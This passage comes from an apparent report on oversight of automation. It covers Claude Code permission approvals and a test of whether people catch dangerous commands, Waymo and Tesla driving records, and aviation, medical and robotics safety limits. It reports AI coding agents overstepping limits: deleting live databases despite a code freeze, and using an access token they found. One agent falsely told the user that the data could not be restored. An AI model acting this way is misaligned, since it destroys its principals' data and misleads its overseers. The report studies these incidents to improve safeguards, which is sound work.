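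People also approved fewer actions by hand as they gained experience. Claude Code at that time asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had used it about 750 times.

These experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. They seem to have moved from approving each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. That can work well for code, which a programmer can usually restore to an earlier version, but it would work badly for an insurer's payments, which are hard to reverse.

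In the products that customers had built, 73% of the agents' actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. This fits what managers told the OECD. People had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. A complex task has too many steps for anyone to approve each one, so tasks where mistakes may be hardest to spot get the least oversight of this kind.

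These figures cover only one company's models, and nearly half of the actions in customers' products were in software engineering. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later. The logs also don't cover the same companies as the surveys, so comparing the two can't show that any particular manager was mistaken.

### Limits that existed only in words

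In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes to the live system. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did.

The freeze failed because it was only an instruction and did not change the agent's permissions. Suppose an agent obeys a rule against deleting data 9,999 times out of 10,000. If it has 1,000 opportunities a day to break the rule, the company should expect a deletion about every ten days. An agent with no access to the live database can't delete it.

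Replit responded by building the limit into its product. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was automatically separating development databases from those that serve customers. It also improved its system for restoring data and began work on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat.

Permissions can also be wider than their owner realises. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was working in a test environment when it deleted the company's live database, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

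The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* explains that the agent ran into a mismatch between login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent used an access token it had found, which PocketOS had not realised could delete volumes. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that the hosting company, Railway, did not require confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. PocketOS eventually recovered its data.

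Afterwards, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, and the founder, Jer Crane (lifeof_jer), published the list in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent could repeat the rules, so clearer wording probably would not have helped. The list is poor evidence of why the agent broke them, because a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

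A token that worked only in the test environment, a delay before deletions took effect, or backups stored elsewhere would have prevented the loss or made it trivial. These ordinary precautions don't depend on the model's judgement, but somebody has to set them up and keep track of them, and companies in a hurry often don't. In Pogorelec's article, a quarter of respondents whose companies had quickly deployed or scaled up AI reported losing visibility into, control over or track of what their agents could access.

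Such stories become public because they are dramatic, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents break their limits. Both of these companies were small, but the problem extends beyond start-ups. Models from several leading AI companies reached real outside systems during security tests in 2026.

### Whether people catch the errors

Most restrictions in use rely at some point on a person approving or rejecting what the AI proposes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. A research company ran an experiment for Anthropic to find out whether people would notice a dangerous request.

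The research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which a separate AI model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline.

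Adding the testers to the automatic check would hardly have helped. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those it missed. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, and 110 would still have gone through.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to replace human approval with the automatic check. The testers also had little to lose. A programmer might read a command more carefully if it could destroy her own company's database, although Lemkin and Crane had no chance to review their agents' commands. Still, even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

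In the chaining model's earlier two-step example, where the AI did both steps and the clerk missed one failure in five, 4.5% of accepted claims had wrong results. If the clerk missed failures as often as the testers did, the share would be about 17%. A clerk who spends ten minutes on each claim should do much better than someone clicking through requests, but perhaps not by the end of a long day on which every claim has looked fine.

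People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve something important. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to perform a single action. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch. But the difference suggests that an insurer might benefit more from having a clerk review ten important decisions a day than from having one approve 200 letters.

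Tony Bader, a technology executive, argues in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that even a careful reviewer may see only what the AI has selected. A recruiter who chooses from an AI-generated shortlist, for example, still makes the final decision but never sees the candidates the AI left out, so approving or rejecting the names on the list can't correct the exclusion of a good candidate. Bader offers this as an opinion rather than a research finding.

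An insurer can use the experiment's method to measure how well its own clerks catch errors. If it slips 100 letters with known errors into their work over several months and they catch 60, they probably catch between 50% and 70% of such errors. The insurer can then decide whether the clerks' signature is worth its cost. The planted letters may also keep the clerks more alert by making errors less rare.

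### A lasting choice or a stage

Pan and colleagues suggest that companies may keep people involved as a design principle, rather than as a stopgap until models improve. When they included prototypes and research systems in their data, agents ran for more steps without a person. They infer that teams reduce autonomy as an agent gets closer to real users. But they compared different systems rather than following the same ones over time, so the more autonomous prototypes could also be early versions of later products.

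The evidence since then suggests that requiring approval for every action is temporary. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely. In August, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

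Companies also had commercial reasons to adopt the automatic check. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted it submitted about 25% more code changes. Some of them may have been more productive to begin with, but few companies would ignore that figure. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted the check because its engineers were so tired of approving requests that they were starting to bypass permissions altogether, so without it they might have ended up with no check at all.

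Limits on what an agent can reach have held up better. Replit added such limits after its failure, and Anthropic's automatic check blocks some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address, unless the user switches to another mode. These limits slow work down little because the agent rarely needs to do what they forbid, whereas approving every action takes time throughout the day.

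Some companies may have become stricter with AI agents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. The share that let agents make certain changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were preparing to do so within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Companies rarely change their policies that quickly, so part of the drop may come from a different mix of respondents.

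Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own experiment suggests they will do this well only if they get few enough review requests to read each one.

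## Driving automation: limited services and driver assistance compared

Like the testers who approved Claude Code's commands, a person watching over a self-steering car has to notice when a system that is nearly always right makes a mistake. Two American companies disagree about whether anyone should have this job. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, restricts where its system works. Its taxis have nobody at the wheel, but they run only in areas the company has mapped and tested. Tesla instead restricts how much its system may do alone. The software in its cars can steer almost anywhere, provided that the owner keeps watching the road. No other industry has come as close to trying the two restrictions side by side.

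The standards body SAE International sorts driving systems into levels. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains that a Level 2 system needs a person who stays alert and can take over at any time, while a Level 4 system does all the driving without supervision under certain conditions. Tesla's driver assistance, which it has sold as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), is Level 2, and Waymo's taxis are Level 4. The levels describe who is responsible for the driving, so a car that drives very well is still Level 2 if its maker expects the owner to catch its mistakes.

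### An operating domain in writing

Since a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on, somebody has to state where and when it may drive. In 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave a permit for a commercial driverless service to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. It set these limits:

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Place | Designated parts of San Francisco |
| Roads | Surface streets |
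| Speed | Up to 30 miles an hour |
| Weather | Rain and light fog allowed |
| Hours | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. |

The speed limit makes a large difference, because a car needs nearly five times as much distance to brake from 65 miles an hour as from 30. The restricted hours are less clearly a precaution. Streets have fewer pedestrians and cyclists at night, but Waymo notes that human drivers generally crash more often per mile late at night.

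The company can build most of these limits into the software, so that it rejects any trip that would leave the area. If thick fog arrives halfway through a trip, a Level 4 car must stop safely on its own. Inside its domain, though, the car has a great deal of autonomy. Control room staff may send guidance to a stuck car, but nobody approves each turn.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its percentages imply roughly these counts:

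| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% fewer |

Almost half of the reduction in injury crashes came at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 such crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. Rear-end crashes fell by only about half, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

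The figures for human drivers are estimates, and most criticism of Waymo's record concerns how the company made them. Waymo starts with police records of crashes and state figures for miles driven, counting only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where its taxis operate. It then gives more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the 32% that are never reported to the police, so every 68 recorded crashes count as 100.

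Without this last step, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Another objection is that the benchmark includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. If sober, attentive drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo would still have about 64% fewer than that group. Their true crash rate is unknown because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

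The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that the taxis are sometimes empty, so a crash has fewer people to hurt, and that Waymo has driven only a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year (thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* gives the criticisms and the company's replies). The first point is reasonable, but an empty taxi can still hit a pedestrian, and Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The second is weak because human drivers would have had a thousand injury crashes over Waymo's miles, which is enough for a statistical comparison.

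The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it is based on three crashes. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be as low as about 85%. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category if it can't obtain the police report in time, so the count could rise.

Researchers at the insurance institute independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, using crash reports that companies filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Its crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, its rate was 4% higher.

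San Francisco is puzzling because Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two studies counted different kinds of crashes over different periods. Part of the gap may also arise because Waymo weights its human benchmark towards busy districts, which makes the benchmark more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do in the same areas is now strong. Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative as saying that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. He is right if "equivalent" means the same street, hour and weather, because the data for that comparison don't exist.

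### City by city

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and took 11 years to offer driverless rides to the public. It then widened its operating domain in steps:

| Step | Driving record by then |
|---|---|
| 2020: Phoenix | About 20 million autonomous miles, almost all with a person at the wheel |
| 2022: San Francisco | Fewer than a million driverless miles |
| 2023: Los Angeles | A million driverless miles |
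| 2024: Austin | A study of 7.1 million driverless miles |
| 2025: freeways | A study of 56.7 million driverless miles, compared with human driving on other roads |
| September 2026: Denver, San Diego and Tampa | 271.3 million driverless miles |

Phoenix was a sensible place to begin because it has little rain and the lowest human rate of injury crashes among the five areas where Waymo publishes a comparison. The move to San Francisco was much bolder. Waymo (2023) reported only two collisions serious enough for a driver to report to the police in its first million driverless miles. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have a serious-injury crash only about once in five million miles, so neither one million miles nor seven million was enough to show whether Waymo's cars had fewer. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) was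 the first of these studies with enough miles for a useful comparison of serious-injury crashes. It covered 56.7 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 12 such crashes.

So Waymo opened in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin before its driverless record could show anything about the worst crashes. Like the engineers of automatic landing, it relied on other evidence, including reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of how well the cars avoid collisions. For freeways, Waymo also had its employees take driverless rides for nearly two years before offering them to the public in November 2025.

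Waymo has since expanded much faster. It served six metropolitan areas in February 2026. By September it served 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles in five markets within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It still opens most cities gradually. In San Diego and Tampa, it first admitted people from a waiting list, and about six weeks later it announced that anyone there could hail a ride (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

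Denver is a harder test because of its winters. None of the cities in Waymo's published comparison gets much snow, so the 271.3 million miles it covers provide almost no evidence about how safe the taxis are on snowy roads.

### Cruise's withdrawal

Cruise also widened its domain quickly, and it did not survive. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, although city officials complained that the cars were obstructing fire crews. Cruise was starting up in several other cities at the same time.

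On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car then pulled over to the kerb, as it was designed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

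Pulling over was meant to be the safe fallback, but it is safe only if the car can detect whether someone is underneath it. No permit limit on roads, speed or weather would have prevented the accident, since it happened on an ordinary city street. A slower expansion would have delayed it, because a smaller fleet meets rare situations less often. That delay might have given engineers time to find the fault in simulation.

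Outsiders also had little evidence to judge the expansion by. The insurance institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles between 2021 and 2024 but could not calculate a rate, because it had mileage figures only for Waymo. Waymo received the same permission on the same day and is still operating, so the permission alone can't explain what went wrong at Cruise. The accusation of misleading the regulator probably did as much damage to Cruise as the accident.

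### A warning where a limit could have been

Tesla's trouble with operating domains started earlier. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes how a Model S using Autopilot drove into a truck's trailer on a highway near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, killing the driver, Joshua Brown.

The highway was divided but had occasional intersections. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads, but the software let them use it there at up to 90 miles an hour, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2017). Brown had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37.5 minutes the system was steering, KQED reports. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, said that Tesla had let him use the system outside the environment it was designed for and look away for too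 long (Fortune, 2017).

The board recommended that carmakers prevent a system from working in conditions it wasn't designed for. The chairman suggested doing this with satellite positioning and maps, which cars already had. The board also asked for a better way to check drivers' attention than sensing their hands on the wheel.

Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate* describes a letter in which the board's next chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained that five other carmakers had told the board what they would do but Tesla had not officially responded. Tesla had, however, changed the software in a way that made misuse more annoying but did not prevent it. Autopilot now warned drivers sooner when they let go of the wheel, with timing that depended partly on the type of road, according to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla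 crash investigation*.

The board had also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can make rules, to find a way to verify that carmakers had built such limits. The board was still repeating the request when NHTSA (2020) replied three years later. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that partial automation has no performance standards.

Like Replit's code freeze, Tesla's limit was stated but not enforced. Enforcing it would have taken away something customers had paid for, and Tesla could say that the driver was responsible.

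Crashes have increased as use of the software has spread. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 crashes with Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in heavily redacted federal records. We can't tell from these counts whether the software is dangerous, because they don't include an estimate of how many crashes the same drivers would have had without it. A crash during use also doesn't prove that the software caused it. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports that investigators found the driver had overridden the software in one fatal case.

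Tesla argues that supervised FSD is clearly safer than manual driving, mainly by comparing its own cars with and without the feature. Using the same vehicles and sensors is an advantage of this comparison. But owners choose when to switch the system on, and they may take over when driving gets difficult. Every mistake an alert owner corrects also counts in the software's favour. Tesla's figures therefore measure the driver and the software together and can't show how the software would perform alone.

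### Tesla takes the driver out

Like Waymo, Tesla started in a small area when it began removing the driver. In June 2025, it launched a taxi service in Austin with 10 to 12 cars and an employee in each to monitor the driving. It began removing the monitors in January 2026, but in August *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the city's fleet seemed to be running without them.

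By December, Tesla's fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, mostly in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser. They include the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and is due to start in Miami on 10 December. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell how many of the 10 million miles Tesla had driven without a monitor. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Tesla drove 558,000 driverless miles in its best week, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week in the spring.

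In July, Tesla announced more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*), a claim that does not rule out incidents Tesla did not consider notable. In the newsletter Motorhead, the Tesla critic Brad Munchen counts three driverless crashes a month in federal reports from May to July, then nine in August and six in September (Motorhead, 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*).

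Crashes per mile probably fell, although Munchen describes a deterioration. By his own figures, the driverless fleet had covered nearly two million miles by the end of September, about five times the total Tesla gave in July. He mentions one driverless crash that injured someone. Two million miles would produce one or two injury crashes at Waymo's rate, and six or seven at the human rate that Waymo uses for Austin. That is mildly encouraging for Tesla, though a few more injury crashes within a couple of weeks could reverse it.

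Munchen also found five crashes in which a remote employee was driving the Tesla taxi as a fallback, usually because it had stopped or could not continue by itself. Three of these crashes have happened since the monitors began to leave. He found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Tesla's taxis may therefore be less autonomous than they look.

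### Restricting place or restricting autonomy

Waymo's limited service has a strong safety record, while Tesla's driver assistance keeps appearing in reports of fatal crashes, but the companies differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to Waymo's strategy. Waymo's cars carry lasers and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla's rely mainly on cameras. Waymo also owns and maintains its taxis, while Tesla sells most of its cars to people who use them as they like, including on rural highways that Waymo has never served. A fair test would compare the same car on the same streets with and without a supervising driver, but nobody has published such a test on a large scale.

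The Waymo and Tesla reports also use different benchmarks. Waymo compares itself with local drivers on city streets. Tesla's second benchmark is a national average based on crashes in which at least one car was towed. The government figures don't separate highways from other roads in a way that fits Tesla's data, so Tesla splits the average using the pattern in its own manually driven cars.

The evidence supports restricting a system's domain. Both companies did so when they removed the driver, even though Tesla had spent years resisting limits on where its driver assistance would work. Software limits also kept systems within their domain far more effectively than warnings in a manual did.

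Waymo's record doesn't support restricting autonomy, because its taxis do all of the driving. If anything, the Williston crash counts against a restriction that depends on someone staying alert beside a machine that rarely needs help. An insurer that followed Waymo's example would let software settle cracked-windscreen claims in one state without a clerk and send every other claim to its staff. An insurer that followed Tesla's would let the software draft decisions on every kind of claim and rely on clerks to notice the bad ones.

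### A start that kept widening

Waymo started with a limited service as a way to reach a much larger one, and it has since expanded. This need not disappoint Aguirre or Tegmark, since a taxi that works in 14 cities can still only drive. But a regulator who approves a small domain should expect a request for a larger one. In August 2026, California approved a wider area for Waymo around San Francisco and Los Angeles and added Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

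The cautious start was slow and expensive. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, while Tesla claims to have reached the same total about 18 months after launching its taxis. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's costs separately, but General Motors spent $10 billion on Cruise, which gives an idea of the scale. Few companies could afford to work for so many years before earning much from it.

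Delay may also have led to injuries that could have been prevented. Waymo estimates that its taxis, which drive more than 4 million miles a week, prevent a serious-injury crash about every eight days. If so, reaching that scale a year earlier would have prevented about 45 such crashes, provided the cars were already as safe. Nobody could have known that they were, and Cruise's experience suggests how harmful a wrong guess might have been.

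Waymo publishes crash comparisons for only five areas, because it hasn't yet driven enough miles in the newer ones, and federal rules do not require any company to report its mileage. The insurance institute's president, David Harkey, said the results show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

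## Sector histories: where limits held and where they gave way

Driverless taxis have carried the public for only six years, too short to show whether limits on automation last. Aviation, medicine, manufacturing and finance have had such limits for much longer, and companies have pushed against them throughout. AI companies have also set limits for themselves, and at least one has already dropped a central promise.

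### Two pilots in every airliner

In the 1940s, a long-haul airliner might carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better equipment gradually replaced the last three. In 1981, a US presidential task force accepted that two pilots could safely fly the next generation of jets without an engineer. Manufacturers have since asked to reduce the crew below two pilots.

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), written for the European regulator, EASA, studied a proposal to let one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone for up to two and a half hours. The aim was to use fewer pilots on long flights. Manufacturers said this might eventually lead to flights with only one pilot on board.

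The researchers used interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments to find out what the second pilot contributes. The second pilot can notice when a colleague falls ill, which took an average of 90 seconds in an earlier simulation. Sensors could not yet do this as well, especially if the pilot was confused rather than unconscious. The second pilot can also catch mistakes. In one simulated flight, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the error only after the other pilot came back. Having a second pilot also lets the first one go to the toilet, which healthy pilots do about every two hours.

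Waking the sleeping pilot in an emergency doesn't fully solve these problems, because people can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. In the experiments, a rule barred newly woken pilots from taking part in any decisions for 15 minutes, but most crews had difficulty following it.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This is weaker than finding that the proposal is dangerous. In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not a rest period had just been cut short. The manufacturers had not shared details of the equipment meant to replace the second pilot. The limit held because the manufacturers had to prove equal safety and had not. Tegmark wants AI companies to bear a similar burden of proof.

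EASA accepted the result and shifted its rulemaking to new cockpit technology for two-pilot crews, but left open the possibility that a "smart cockpit" could one day justify smaller crews. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) calls the decision a temporary pause, attributes it partly to opposition from pilots' unions, and predicts that Airbus will continue its research. The unions still oppose smaller crews. The pilots' federation IFALPA has argued before the UN's aviation agency that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot, and ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describes cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers joining the campaign.

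Commercial pressure to relax the two-pilot rule was weaker than the publicity suggested. Rutten and colleagues found that relaxing it would save an airline very little unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts, which nobody seemed to be planning. So nobody has yet proposed a change to the rule that would save airlines a lot of money.

In the United States, a similar rule requiring two pilots on some small jets weakened over forty years. In 1984, the FAA began to let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets that it had certified for two. According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), the first exemption went to Cessna because no data showed that flying with one pilot would be less safe. Later exemptions went to training companies, which approved individual pilots and then had no further involvement with them.

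In 2024, the FAA began checking whether these companies were following its conditions. It found incomplete records, improper tests and some falsified documents. Of the 14 exemption holders in one category, 13 lost their exemption or could not extend it. The agency ended the whole arrangement in September 2026. It also reported that these jets, flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations certified for one pilot. That comparison doesn't show how much a second pilot helps, because both groups flew with one, and it doesn't account for hours flown, because the FAA calculated the rate per aircraft.

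The pressure returned within days, when two industry groups asked for a delay (Ryan, 2026, *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*). The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, conceded that the decision had looked abrupt but said it rested on years of data (AIN, 2026, *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion*). He also supported looking for another legal route to single-pilot flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

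### How a small function grew on the 737 MAX

A limit on the Boeing 737 MAX gave way before the aircraft carried any passengers. The new model's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on older 737s, which made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail.

The first version of MCAS was very narrow. It acted only at high speed, and only when both the angle of the wing to the oncoming air and the force of the manoeuvre were unusually high. It could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016, test pilots found a similar handling problem at low speed. Engineers dropped the force condition, because slow flight doesn't produce such forces, and let MCAS move the tail by 2.5 degrees, because the tail has less effect at low speed. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS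 could start again a few seconds later.

Each change had a sensible reason, but together they allowed one faulty sensor to push the nose down repeatedly, with four times the original authority. Boeing had rated a false activation in normal flight as a "major" failure because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counteract it within seconds. Aviation rules allow a single faulty sensor to cause a major failure, but not a catastrophic one. Boeing did not fully reassess the function after expanding it. Dominic Gates reported in *The Seattle Times* in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had sent to the FAA still gave the limit as 0.6 degrees.

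The FAA could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Boeing was in a hurry to match a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft describes a contract under which Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the FAA had required that training. Boeing persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

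Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States. Boeing had relaxed the limits on MCAS, its automated flight-control software, in 2016 and restored them in a stricter form only after the second crash. The corrected version compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and can't overpower the pilots.

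This was scope creep during development, and an insurer could easily repeat it. Suppose the insurer tests an assistant that may waive late fees of up to $20, and a manager later raises the limit to $2,000 because the assistant has worked well. The test results on file would then be from a system that could do much less harm.

### Approved uses in medicine

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular conditions, but American doctors may legally prescribe it for others, which is called *off-label* use. The FDA can punish a company for promoting such uses but has no authority over the prescription itself.

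A large share of prescribing is off-label, meaning that the drug is prescribed for a use regulators have not approved. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, studied 160 common drugs using data from 2001. They estimated that 21% of use was off-label, or about 150 million cases a year, and that 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support. For gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, the off-label share was 83%. Its maker, Warner-Lambert, pleaded guilty to illegal promotion in 2004 and, together with its parent company, Pfizer, paid $430 million.

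Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016) later measured the harm in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, which followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec, where 12% of prescriptions were off-label. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that side effects serious enough to stop treatment were 44% more common with off-label use. The increase was 54% for off-label uses without strong evidence, while those with strong evidence were about as safe as approved uses. The study was observational, so sicker patients may explain part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that the label protects patients mainly because it stands for evidence, and that off-label prescribing based on good evidence adds little risk.

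Medical devices have drifted in another way. The maker of a moderate-risk device can usually avoid a clinical trial by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older device may have reached the market the same way, so small differences can add up over several generations. DePuy sold a metal hip implant in the United States on this basis and recalled it in 2010, when about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the process, but it remains the usual route.

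Most AI medical devices on the American market were cleared through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to one already legally marketed. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced these equivalence claims in *The Lancet Digital Health* and found that more than a third of the AI devices could be traced back to devices without AI. A regulator can therefore clear a learned model partly because it resembles conventional software, although the two may fail in different ways.

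US rules allow AI in medical devices to change after approval, within limits agreed in advance. Since December 2022, a maker has been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. According to the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe each intended change, how the maker will test it, and what new risks it could bring. The maker can then carry out those changes without a new application. For example, a company that sells breast-screening software could retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner if it still finds enough cancers in an agreed test. The company could not use the plan to start selling the software for lung scans, because that would be a new intended use.

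Boeing would have benefited from a plan like this. It lets a product improve but requires someone to decide in advance how far the product may change and what evidence each change needs.

### From cages to speed limits for robots

In January 1979, a robot arm in a Ford casting plant in Michigan struck and killed a worker, Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. A jury later awarded his family $10 million from the robot's manufacturer. By the early 1990s, American and international standards called for keeping people and moving robots apart. Factories usually did this with a fence whose gate cut the robot's power when opened.

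The cage around an industrial robot physically limits where the robot can operate, whatever its software does, but it doesn't protect people who go inside. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US workplace safety institute NIOSH, counted 41 deaths involving robots between 1992 and 2017, many of them during maintenance.

Cages also take up floor space and prevent a person and a robot from working on the same part. In 2008, the Danish company Universal Robots began selling a light robot arm that could work without a fence in some settings. Standards bodies responded by working out what a cage had to achieve and whether something else could do the same. They accepted two main alternatives for a robot that keeps moving near people.

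One safeguard is to keep the worker and the robot arm a safe distance apart. Suppose a worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the worker at 1 metre per second. The arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 to stop. The worker covers 64 centimetres in that time and the arm about 25, so the arm must start to react when they are at least 89 centimetres apart, plus a margin for sensor errors.

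The other is to allow contact but make it harmless. To set the limits, German researchers pressed on the bodies of 100 volunteers and recorded when pressure became pain. A technical specification published in 2016 turned such results into maximum forces for different parts of the body. If F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part and μ is the combined effective mass of the robot and the body part, the robot's maximum speed is

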